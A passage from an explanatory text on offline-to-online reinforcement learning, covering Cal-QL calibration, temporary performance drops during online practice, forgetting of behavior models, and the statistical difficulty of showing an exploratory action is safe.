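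*Calibrated Q-learning* (Cal-QL), a 2023 version of CQL, prevents this by not pushing values below an estimate of the behavior policy's return. If the average driver scores 0.62, Cal-QL can't push the usual road's estimate below 0.62, so the new road no longer looks better. *FORCE* (2026) uses Cal-QL to prepare a robot's vision-language-action model for practice.

Calibration helps in some cases but not all. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) found that practice with Cal-QL improved policies more often than practice with implicit Q-learning did, and that practice with implicit Q-learning made policies worse in almost every task. In a longer run on the hopping robot, implicit Q-learning's performance fell sharply, then recovered and passed its starting level within a million steps, so a developer who stopped early would have concluded that practice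 does harm.

More recent results suggest the drop can be short. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured it in 24 runs of a new method, HiP3. Half of the runs returned to their starting level within about 12,000 steps, and all did within 38,000. On one dataset from a running robot, performance fell by 8.3% with HiP3 and 17.2% with Cal-QL when the task changed between the two phases, and by 1.2% and 2.1% when it stayed the same. The paper recommends keeping the offline policy as a fallback during early practice.

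A learner can also fail because it forgets. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces failures to diverging Q-values and to rapidly growing errors on the original data. It predicts which approach will work by comparing the pretrained policy with its dataset.

*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studied learners that no longer have the original data when practice begins. Many methods use cloning to keep training their model of the demonstrators' behavior during practice. Without the old data, this model learns from the policy's own recent attempts, so it soon forgets the original behavior, and the policy tries a narrower range of actions. Freezing the model at the end of offline training worked better across seven groups of simulated tasks. Here a fixed anchor to the old behavior helped the learner improve, whereas the summarizing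 models usually did better with a moving one.

Practice can take a learner well past its demonstrators, as the robot experiments showed, but it exposes people to the actions that pessimism would have avoided. A fallback policy can restore performance after a bad trial, but it can't undo an accident that happened during the trial. Showing that an action is safe also takes far more evidence than showing that it is usually good. After 17 trips on route D without a crash, the learner would prefer D to B, yet the true crash rate could be as high as 16%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trips without a crash.
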